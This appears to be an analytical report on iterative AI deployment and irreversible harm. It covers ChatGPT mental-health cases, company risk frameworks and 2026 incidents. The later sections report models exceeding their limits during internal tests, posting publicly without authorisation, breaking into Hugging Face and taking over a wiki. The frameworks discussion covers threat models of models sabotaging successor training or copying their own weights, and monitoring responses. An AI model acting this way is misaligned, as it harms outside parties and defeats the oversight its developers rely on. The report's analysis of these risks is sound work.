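The numbers of people are rough. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so the columns overlap. OpenAI also warned that a system sensitive enough to catch most rare cases will wrongly flag other people. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are planning suicide, and the system flags 900 of them along with 600 other users. It would report 1,500 people, or 0.15 per cent, when the true share was 0.10 per cent, and it would still miss 100 of the users planning suicide.

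Even exact numbers would not show that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. The 0.15 per cent includes people who talk to ChatGPT because they are already suicidal, whether the conversation helps them or makes them worse. OpenAI did not compare these users with similar people who don't use ChatGPT.

A randomised trial of an update could provide better evidence, because OpenAI could compare users who received it with users who kept the old version. But if a serious harm is rare, a trial large enough to detect it may not be safe. If an update raised the number of people showing signs of psychosis or mania by a fifth, a trial with 10,000 people in each group would find about eight cases instead of seven, which could easily be chance. With a million in each group, it would find about 840 instead of 700. That difference would be hard to dismiss as chance, but the update would already have harmed about 140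 people in the trial.

### What OpenAI changed

The improvements in October 2025 are the strongest evidence that OpenAI learned from these events. More than 170 clinicians helped. Some wrote ideal answers, and others rated the results, agreeing with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models.

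These figures measure the quality of answers, not what happened to the people who received them. It is also unclear how quickly OpenAI applied the lessons of the sycophancy rollback to later models. The August 2025 version of GPT-5, released more than three months after the rollback, gave acceptable answers in only 27 per cent of the hard conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the failure rate in ordinary use would have been far lower. But OpenAI could have run such a test before releasing GPT-5.

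Someone in danger may need another person to step in, even if ChatGPT gives better answers. In 2025 OpenAI said that it would send conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who might contact the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It also has a practical reason for caution, since an alert for each of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning would mean about 170,000 alerts a day, many of them mistaken.

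In September, however, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and allowed the company to contact the police in rare cases of acute distress. That month OpenAI also introduced parental controls, which alert parents who have linked their account to their child's. In May 2026 it let adults name a trusted contact for ChatGPT to notify, and began using what it calls safety summaries to track signs of risk that emerge only over several conversations.

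ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, combined many of these protections with reminders to take a break. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that users paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations where a reminder appeared. Many of those conversations might have ended within five minutes anyway, so to measure the effect, OpenAI would have to compare them with similar conversations in which no reminder appeared.

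On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published much worse results. It tested the teen version with more than 4,000 prompts, and no parent's account received an alert within an hour of an explicit disclosure of a crisis, as Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?* reports. Referrals to crisis hotlines had become less frequent after the teen version launched. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active once a parent links the accounts, and that the testers may have finished too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. The test used little more than a dozen accounts, so it can't show how often alerts fail across all families, but a delay of hours before alerts start working is dangerous.

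On 30 October OpenAI announced further limits on what ChatGPT tells teenagers about weapons, and said it would be able to end conversations with users who seemed fixated on violence. It said it had referred more than 200 cases to the police between July and September, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. It also announced a Community Safety Report, with anonymised cases and data on the company's response to threats of violence. The first edition, covering the second half of 2026, is due in early 2027, so outsiders can't yet use it to judge whether these measures work.

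### How OpenAI describes the harm

OpenAI has described these events in several ways. After the sycophancy rollback, it wrote mostly about the lessons it had learned. In October 2025 it described rare failures in some sensitive situations, where "the model may not behave as intended". In court it has blamed a user's misuse. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) called the incidents "incredibly heartbreaking" and asked the public to "reserve judgment" while the courts established the facts.

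OpenAI has sometimes left the events out altogether. In April 2026 it published a statement on community safety that discussed mass shootings in general terms but did not mention Tumbler Ridge. The next day, seven families of victims there made their lawsuits public. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, objected that a reader who didn't know the background would think OpenAI was trying to prevent a danger that was still theoretical.

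None of these statements describes a death as a harm to be accepted in order to learn from releasing models, and OpenAI does not appear to have said whether the learning justified the harm. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, came closest in August 2026 when she said, "Any one of these instances is too many" (quoted in NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*, 2026). Taken literally, her remark would rule out the defence that some irreversible harm is acceptable if a technology is useful. She was more likely expressing regret, which leaves open whether OpenAI thinks the harm was justified.

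OpenAI has a legal reason to avoid the question. If it called such deaths an expected harm, plaintiffs could argue that it had foreseen them. But OpenAI also didn't weigh what it learned against the harm when it explained the sycophancy update in May 2025, three months before the Raines sued. Its own risk rules don't require it to, because such deaths fall below their threshold for severe harm.

### Whether users agreed to the risk

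The complaint that OpenAI experiments on the public is more serious when it concerns particular people. Someone in a medical trial knows about the trial, hears about the risks and can leave. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so the people who received it had little chance to refuse. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the state attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. The states frame this as deception, but it also bears on consent, because if the allegation is true, even users who thought about the risk did so with misleading information.

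After the rollback, OpenAI said it would sometimes test updates first on users who had opted in. This is an improvement, but volunteers who enjoy trying new software probably differ from people in a crisis, so the trial might miss the most serious harm. A teenager cannot give the consent an adult can, someone with delusions may be unable to judge the risk, and Suzanne Adams and the children in Tumbler Ridge had no say in whether to take it.

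If individual consent can't work, independent approval might take its place, as van de Poel proposed for experimental technologies in general. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the parents of Mathias, who died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026, are asking for children's access to ChatGPT to be restricted until somebody independent has verified that it is safe. They allege that ChatGPT drew him into increasingly dark philosophical discussions and did not alert them when he asked about ending his life, 23 days before his death. If their account is accurate, the parental controls and improved model of the previous autumn did not protect him.

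OpenAI's main reply is that keeping people away from ChatGPT would harm them too. Its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity, and compares a ban until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. The company also believes that ChatGPT can support people in distress and guide them towards friends, family or professionals. The lawsuits alone give a one-sided picture of ChatGPT's effects, because the families of people who died can sue, while nobody can identify the people who may be alive because ChatGPT helped them.

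This is a good argument for having ChatGPT, but a weak one for releasing the April 2025 update when OpenAI did. Users already had the previous version and would have kept its benefits if OpenAI had spent another two weeks investigating its testers' doubts. The people who received the update were exposed to a new risk for what OpenAI had expected to be a subtle improvement. A product that saves many lives can still cause a death its maker should have prevented, just as a good doctor can be negligent with one patient.

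### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm

Another defence is that laboratory tests missed the problem and only real use exposed it. That is true of the April update, but the tests missed sycophancy because OpenAI had not included one for it. Its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, and its own testers had sensed a problem. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which suggests it could have done so earlier. Deploying to learn is worthwhile only if, among other conditions, nobody could have learned the lesson another way, and OpenAI did not meet that condition for this fault.

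OpenAI did learn some things from real use that it might not have found otherwise. In May 2025 it wrote that users were turning to ChatGPT for help with intimate problems far more than a year earlier. KnowTechie's *OpenAI reveals how it’s battling scammers, spies, and sadbots* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged later that year that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations. By October it had built a test from realistic long conversations and estimated that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable on it. A tester who asks one question at a time would not see that weakness, and OpenAI may have needed to watch real users to learn that they talk to a chatbot for hours about their despair.

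But OpenAI could learn this from the models people were already using, without releasing a more agreeable one. And if more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, OpenAI could also learn from the many near misses in their conversations. It published its first estimates two months after the Raines sued.

Nobody could have predicted which users would die, but the general danger was much easier to foresee, because before GPT-4's release in 2023 testers had got an early version to encourage self-harm. OpenAI's claim in court that Adam Raine's use was "unforeseeable" is also hard to reconcile with its case for iterative deployment, which is that people will use a model in ways its developer cannot predict. A company that releases models partly to discover such uses should expect some to be dangerous. Whether that expectation makes OpenAI legally responsible for a particular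 death is for the courts to decide.

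## 2023 to 2026: How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta treat irreversible harm

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI, release AI models in succession and learn from each one. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. All three companies have published rules or plans for the gravest dangers, but they differ over how sudden progress can be, what "irreversible" applies to, and what should stop a release.

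### When observing harm is not enough

In April 2025, a month after OpenAI's statement on continuous progress, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan for avoiding "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. For many lesser risks, they recommend an approach very like iterative deployment, which they call "observe and mitigate". A developer releases a technology in stages of increasing scope, looks for harm through monitoring and incident reports, and adds safeguards against the problems it finds. They prefer this to heavy precaution because premature rules can backfire. Deregulating airlines, for example, brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

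They reject the method for severe harms because developers "cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild". They cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A test explosion would have risked the disaster itself, so the scientists had to rule it out by theoretical analysis.

Shah and colleagues let society decide exactly which harms count as severe, but they exclude any harm that happens regularly. A self-driving car crash would not count, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. Some permanent harms to individuals would therefore be handled by "observe and mitigate". This is a clearer answer than OpenAI has given, but an uncomfortable one, because society's tolerance of existing road deaths doesn't show that it should accept more from a new source, or that the people at risk have agreed to the risk.

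Precaution is difficult too, because a developer that prepares for a danger before anyone has seen it must work from thin evidence and may build safeguards that turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. As a compromise, they propose that developers prepare now for dangers that could arise from foreseeable improvements in AI, and wait until they know more before preparing for more speculative ones, including new risks from superintelligence. Waiting is safe only if the warning comes before the danger does, so the compromise depends on how AI progresses.

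### How sudden progress can be

The Google DeepMind plan assumes "approximate continuity", which means that AI's general capabilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power, data and research effort used to produce them. It does not assume that progress will be steady over time. If automated researchers gave a company ten times as much research effort, and progress kept pace with effort, a year's worth of advances would take about five weeks, and the assumption would still hold. OpenAI's continuity claim did not distinguish between continuity relative to inputs and continuity over time.

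Shah and colleagues support the assumption with four kinds of evidence:

- **Other technologies.** Large jumps are rare where many people are working to improve something, because overall progress combines many small advances and the unsolved problems hold back the solved ones.
- **Broad tests of AI.** One study predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. Another, which extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computing power, was off by up to 20 points.
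- **Single tasks.** Sudden gains do happen, but most reported ones are smaller than 50 percentage points. The researchers found only a few cases where a model went from guessing to more than 90 per cent. GPT-3 did so on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a test that its designers had chosen to trip up language models.
- **Theories of future jumps.** They find most of these weak. The best, in their view, is that some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once.

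Shah and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their approach. Some researchers argue that sudden gains only look sudden because of all-or-nothing scoring, since performance often rises smoothly if testers give partial credit. Shah and colleagues answer that this may be hindsight, because people tend to identify the smoother measure only after the jump, and that what matters in practice is usually whether a model can finish the task. They also worry that somebody outside the company could discover a technique that makes an already released model much more capable, suddenly giving users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

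Shah and colleagues' plan can tolerate some surprises if they are not too large, too frequent or too general. This is more useful than only claiming continuity, because a developer could check it by recording how often its models exceed its forecasts and by how much. Shah and colleagues do not say how many surprises the plan can tolerate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that AI systems that improve AI could bring compounding returns, with an effect much like a sudden jump. Shah and colleagues largely accept his argument for progress over time. They reply that the acceleration would come from a rapid increase in research effort, so capabilities would still be continuous relative to effort, and developers could also use AI to speed up safety research. This is a reasonable answer for work inside a laboratory, but it is less helpful for everyone outside, because the schedules of legislatures,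 courts and schools would not speed up with AI research. The researchers also admit that they cannot predict whether automation will help safety research as much as it helps capabilities.

Anthropic began from nearly the opposite premise, that large models differ in kind from small ones. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published two weeks after OpenAI's plan for AGI, agrees that more computing power brings predictable improvement overall, but also describes "sudden, unpredictable changes" as models grow. Anthropic gave this as a reason to build the most advanced models itself, since some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety techniques work only on large models.

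This is an argument for building advanced models, not for releasing them. Anthropic wrote that its evidence about AI came mostly from "computational experiments", meaning training and testing, rather than from public use. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of deploying it. It began releasing Claude only when the gap between the model and publicly available AI had narrowed, because it did not want safety research to speed up the spread of dangerous technology.

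Anthropic also gave a reason to distrust a good safety record. In its most pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, but the world might look like the optimistic scenario until very powerful systems exist. Suppose someone gives the pessimistic scenario a 10 per cent chance. If ten years of manageable problems are equally likely in both scenarios, the chance is still 10 per cent after those ten years. If they are half as likely in the pessimistic scenario, the chance falls only to about 5 per cent. Anthropic concluded that developers should act as though they might be in the pessimistic scenario until they have good evidence that they are not.

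Meta has made no comparable claim about continuity, and notes in its risk framework that experts disagree considerably about how AI will develop. In the same framework, though, it predicts what a new model will be able to do from a "reference class" of similar models. This method works best if new models resemble old ones, so Meta relies on some continuity without defending it.

### Which harms the companies call irreversible

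Google DeepMind's researchers define severe harm by its size. They give risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples, but a harm does not have to be permanent to count as severe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. Such a system might carry out sabotage "leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successor or with the evidence about whether the successor is safe. It adds that irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed.

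If a model quietly weakened a safety test, the chance of a later catastrophe might rise from 1 per cent to 3 per cent. No catastrophe would follow in 97 cases out of 100, and there would be no injury to investigate at the time in any of them. A developer waiting for a visible failure would learn nothing. Iterative deployment depends on lessons carrying over from one system to the next, and here the older system would be corrupting those lessons. Irreversible harm does not always go unnoticed, however. If a model copied its own weights to outside servers, staff might notice within minutes and still be unable to recall them.

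Anthropic also addresses permanent mistakes in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how the model should behave and is used in its training. Anthropic writes that humanity does not have to get everything right in the transition to powerful AI, but does have to avoid mistakes it cannot recover from. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have flawed values or be wrong, and people need to be able to correct them. But the constitution guides Claude's behaviour, not Anthropic's decisions about releases, and a model whose training has gone wrong may not follow it.

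Meta's Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025) made permanence part of a formal test in February 2025, two months before OpenAI adopted its version. Its four criteria were much like OpenAI's later ones and included that an outcome be "instantaneous or irremediable", but it had no separate criterion for measurability. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and described catastrophic effects as "potentially irreversible". The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) called Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession", but found "concerning omissions and ambiguities" in the framework.

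In April 2026, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* kept the four criteria and filled a large gap by adding loss of control. Meta defines this as people losing the ability to steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a large effect on the world, with no feasible way of recovering it. Meta tests for two early failures rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow. In one, developers can no longer judge a model's safety before release, and in the other, they can no longer monitor its behaviour afterwards. This is a sensible way to handle an irreversible danger because it focuses on preserving people's ability to correct AI systems while they still have it.

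### What stops a release

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable.

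Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. In its view, if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wants to prepare for it. Anthropic (2026) also said the rewrite was meant to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

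But every developer can reason this way. If five companies each add an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, each can call its own share small, even though the total is almost 5 per cent. Anthropic has some protections against abuse of this argument. It promises to say openly when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer normally decide whether the risks are acceptable, but the board and the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any decision that depends heavily on comparison with other developers' risks.

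Some promises to stop remain, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic says it will delay development and deployment if it has clear evidence that it alone is about to have a model that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it may end the delay sooner if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This gives a careful leader time to work, but the promise no longer binds once a rival catches up, when the pressure to take an irreversible step may be greatest. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

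The policy also requires outside review of Anthropic's risk reports in some cases, such as when the company removes important details from a public report on its most capable models. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and trustees do, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. The company hopes to complete these reviews before the board sees a report, but does not yet require it. A late review of a hosted model is still useful because Anthropic can restrict access afterwards, though it is much less useful for any harm that happens in the first month.

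In his note *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak complained that the company's 2023 essay did not discuss the "enormous net incentives to accelerate" that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would face, though the essay did acknowledge the tension between frontier research and acceleration. Anthropic's best reply in 2023 was its promise to make public commitments that would limit what it could build, and it published the first version of the policy six months later. The rewritten policy weakens that reply. Anthropic now argues that a company acting alone cannot make the world safe. That may be true, but someone worried about incentives would also expect a company under competitive pressure to reach that conclusion.

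Anthropic has nonetheless held back a model since the rewrite. In April 2026, citing a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to hack, it limited the model to selected organisations so that they could use it to secure their software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The two-month gap gave defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers could use such a model. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had found no such benefit in GPT-2's staged release, because no software maker could issue a fix for fake text.

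The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This weakens the case for the programme, since defenders mainly need to find flaws, while attackers need to exploit them. It also supports the decision not to release the model to everyone at once. A seven-month lead in one skill is roughly the kind of surprise that Google DeepMind's plan is meant to handle, and Anthropic could cope with it because it had not yet given the public access.

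Meta's rules have changed in the other direction on paper. In 2025 it labelled its critical threshold "stop development" and its high threshold "do not release". In 2026 it changed these to "develop with mitigations" and "deploy with mitigations". The practical difference is smaller, because the 2025 rules also let Meta continue once safeguards had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Meta also made the thresholds easier to reach. A model once had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to count as critical, but now it generally only has to contribute substantially to one. Still, the labels set the default, and someone arguing for a delay inside Meta can no longer cite a rule labelled "stop development".

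How much safety the rules provide depends on what Meta accepts as adequate safeguards. For example, Meta says that on one test of requests related to biological weapons, a model above the moderate threshold should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time, and at least 40 per cent of the time when testers use typical tricks to get past its refusals. Many of these requests would not give anyone a weapon on their own, and Meta says it may demand more from riskier models. Still, the 40 per cent standard is weak protection against irreversible harm, because if a trick worked 60 per cent of the time and each attempt were independent, someone who tried twice would have an 84 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

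Google DeepMind has a separate set of rules for dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Safety Framework. Shah and colleagues explain that the company tests for such capabilities and adds safeguards if it finds them. To justify a release, it would have to argue either that the model cannot cause severe harm or that specialists tried to defeat the safeguards and did not get far enough to cause such harm. The researchers call their own plan a roadmap with many open problems, so it is better evidence of how they think about irreversible harm than of what would make Google withhold a model.

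### How Meta reconciles irremediable harm with open weights

Meta applies its irremediability test to catastrophic outcomes, not to releases. The framework therefore allows Meta to publish the weights of a model that could not contribute substantially to a disaster such as a biological attack. This position is coherent, but it leaves very little room for mistakes because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published.

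Meta's 2026 framework partly accounts for this. When Meta considers publishing weights, it assumes that attackers will train the model further, and it trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the model's maximum capability there. OpenAI used much the same method before releasing gpt-oss. Meta also considers tools that people could combine with the model, but only those that exist at the time, so later discoveries could make its test results outdated, as they could OpenAI's.

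Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* criticised Meta's approach in November 2024, after Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Meta's Llama models to develop AI tools. Meta said this use was unauthorised. Transformer replied that Meta could not enforce its policy, because the additional "safety layer" was an optional download and researchers in one study had removed Llama 2's safety training for $200. It accepted that people also get past the safeguards on hosted models, but pointed out that the companies behind those models can fix the weakness and ban the user.

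Meta replies that openness makes AI safer in other ways. In the 2025 framework, it argued that publishing weights lets outsiders assess a model independently, which improves the field's understanding of risk. This is a real advantage, and it partly answers the old complaint that hosting a model shuts researchers out. But the outsiders' findings can improve only later models, not the copies already in circulation.

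In an August 2026 essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called concentrated control the biggest risk from AI (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). On this view, the permanence of open weights is partly a virtue, because no company or government can later take the technology away from people who have it. Refusing to publish weights could also contribute to irreversible harm, because a small group with sole control of very powerful AI might be impossible to dislodge. Critics thought Zuckerberg was not fully reckoning with the risks of rapid development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One of them, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies.

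The argument about concentration would be stronger if Meta published its best models. In early 2025 the company wrote that "open sourcing AI is not optional; it is essential" (TechRadar, *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*). That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Over the following year Meta released both open and proprietary models. Alongside the August 2026 essay, it published Muse Glimmer, a group of small models that can run on a laptop. It also said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

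CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that on 15 October Meta released an open version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters, which can run on two powerful desktop computers. Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training because people can modify open weights, and that the model had passed release criteria based on its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). By then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept proprietary. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Alexandr Wang, who helps lead Meta's AI work, said that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of security and performance.

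Meta's current position is therefore closer to its competitors' than Zuckerberg's essay suggests. It hosts its strongest model and publishes weaker ones. This is a reasonable approach because publishing weights is irreversible, and Meta can first watch how people use a hosted model. But Meta learns little this way about what people will do once they can remove the model's safeguards and no longer have to hide from Meta. The approach also weakens the argument about concentration, since people who download Muse Spark still do not have the most powerful system.

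### What the companies leave out

Google DeepMind's researchers set aside structural risks. They define these as harms that arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and that changing one person's behaviour or one system's safeguards would not have prevented. Their examples include AI gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities, surveillance that makes dictatorships permanent, and a whole society adopting the values of a single AI assistant. These are among the most plausible ways for small steps to add up to a permanent loss. The researchers call structural risks serious, but think addressing them requires new norms or institutions, and that each risk may need its own solution.

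The Google DeepMind researchers also write that these harms develop slowly enough that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract" them. But Kulveit and colleagues, whom they cite, argue that as humans gradually lose influence, they may have many years to act but less and less power to do so. The Google DeepMind researchers can fairly reply that a technical paper cannot redesign political institutions, and that better methods for aligning AI would help any government that wanted to regulate it. Still, Google's decisions about products, prices and lobbying also affect how quickly institutions come to depend on AI, and the company can change those decisions without waiting for a technical solution.

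The definition in Meta's framework excludes catastrophic harms that may unfold gradually or be partly remediable, and Meta leaves these to other processes. Yet the part of the framework on dangers that need more research describes people handing more and more supervision to AI and losing the skills to do it themselves, until effective intervention is no longer feasible. Meta evidently recognises that a slow change can become irreversible. It has not explained how a test for instantaneous or irremediable outcomes would catch such a change before that point.

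Meta covers one kind of harm that builds up across many victims. Its list of catastrophic outcomes includes fraud and extortion large enough to cause many casualties or significant financial loss. Fraud against very large numbers of people, committed with an AI system's help, could therefore qualify, though the loss of one victim's savings would not.

Anthropic limits its catastrophic-risk policy to the most extreme harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and says its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society deal with other concerns. The death of a single user therefore falls outside its rules for catastrophic risk, as it does at the other two companies. All three can defend this as a division of labour, since a team that prepares for pandemics is not the right one to review conversations about self-harm. But none of these documents requires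 a company to delay a release because it might permanently injure a small number of people.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it assume continuity? | Yes, relative to computing power, data and research effort, but not over time | Only for overall performance; expects sudden changes in particular abilities | Takes no stated position, but predicts new models from similar ones |
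| Which harms does it treat as irreversible? | Existential risks, as the clearest cases of severe harm | Unnoticed sabotage that raises the odds of catastrophe; mistakes humanity cannot recover from | Catastrophic outcomes that nobody can feasibly remedy; loss of control that people cannot regain |
| What stops a release? | Dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards | The judgement of its leaders; its firm promises to delay depend on competitors | Catastrophic risk that safeguards cannot reduce to a moderate level |
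| What does it leave out? | Structural risks, and new risks from superintelligence | Harms below the catastrophic level, which it leaves to other policies | Gradual or partly remediable harms, which it leaves to other processes |

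## 2026: Security incidents, withheld models and the case against trial and error

In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could coordinate leading AI projects, including "slowing frontier development when needed". They also planned to build an automated AI researcher, and thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had paused training twice on its own initiative and withheld a model it had planned to release in October.

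### Harm before release

On 20 July, OpenAI reported that a model built to work alone for long periods had repeatedly overstepped its limits during internal use, in ways existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. When it replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour.

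"Deployment" here meant use by OpenAI's own staff, whereas in 2023 Altman had mainly meant release to the public. Starting inside the company is safer, because a failure there normally reaches fewer people. In one of these failures, however, the model posted to a public benchmark without authorisation, and other participants saw the post before staff withdrew it. Six later record-setting entries cited the post, including one from a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the post, used the method and credited it. The post described a faster way to train a small language model, so nobody was hurt. If it had contained a patient's records, withdrawing it just as quickly would not have prevented the disclosure.

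The next day OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were the source. The models obtained limited private data, and some private test data ended up in a public dataset. The models also entered accounts on four other services.

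Most of the argument over iterative deployment is about what happens after customers get a model. OpenAI had not released this model to customers, and promising never to do so would not have made Hugging Face any safer. Hugging Face also could not have consented to the risk, because it did not know the test was taking place.

OpenAI had also switched off some of the protections that its customers' versions have, because the test was meant to measure the most the models could do. A developer needs such measurements to decide whether a release is safe. But testing a sufficiently capable model can be as dangerous as releasing it, so testing before release no longer guarantees that the first serious failure happens where it can do no harm.

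The reported damage was limited. Hugging Face could rebuild servers and replace passwords, but neither company could undo the exposure of private data. A defender of trial and error can reasonably call this the kind of bounded failure that the policy is meant to let developers learn from.

Outside experts disagreed about what kind of failure it was. According to Common Dreams, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to the words "rogue" and "loss of human control". In her view, the models had followed a faulty reward on a task that people had given them, using access that people had provided. Her correction is useful because it points to repairs that engineers can make, but it doesn't lessen the harm to a victim or explain why nobody at OpenAI stopped the models in time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute drew a conclusion that holds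 under either description: testing models just before commercial release is not enough, and governments need to see what companies are building and what their most advanced systems are doing.

### A warning shot

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, differed in tone from the July post about internal use. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and evidence that loss of control was now possible, and wrote that it "should never have occurred". The two statements are compatible, since a company can learn from an event it should have prevented, but in the second OpenAI admits that it could have learned the lesson with less harm.

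OpenAI's own account supports this. One of its teams had noticed early signs of the behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the breach, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not grasp the signs' significance. OpenAI also estimated that if its current monitoring system had been running on those tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. The company already used such monitors on much of its other work but had not extended them to these tests.

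According to OpenAI, it responded by pausing reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models train or take tests with access to tools, which adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that work needs. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the pause came to light days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down.

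Other developers can learn from a warning shot only if they hear about it. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki in an earlier incident, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters broke the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI has since introduced a procedure for investigating and disclosing such events, and has published several other reports. The wiki incident closely resembled what later happened to Hugging Face, and a public account of it might have led someone to ask the right questions before July.

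### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI was still investigating the breach on 7 August, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra had played no part in the breach. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating, which it had never given to a model before, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

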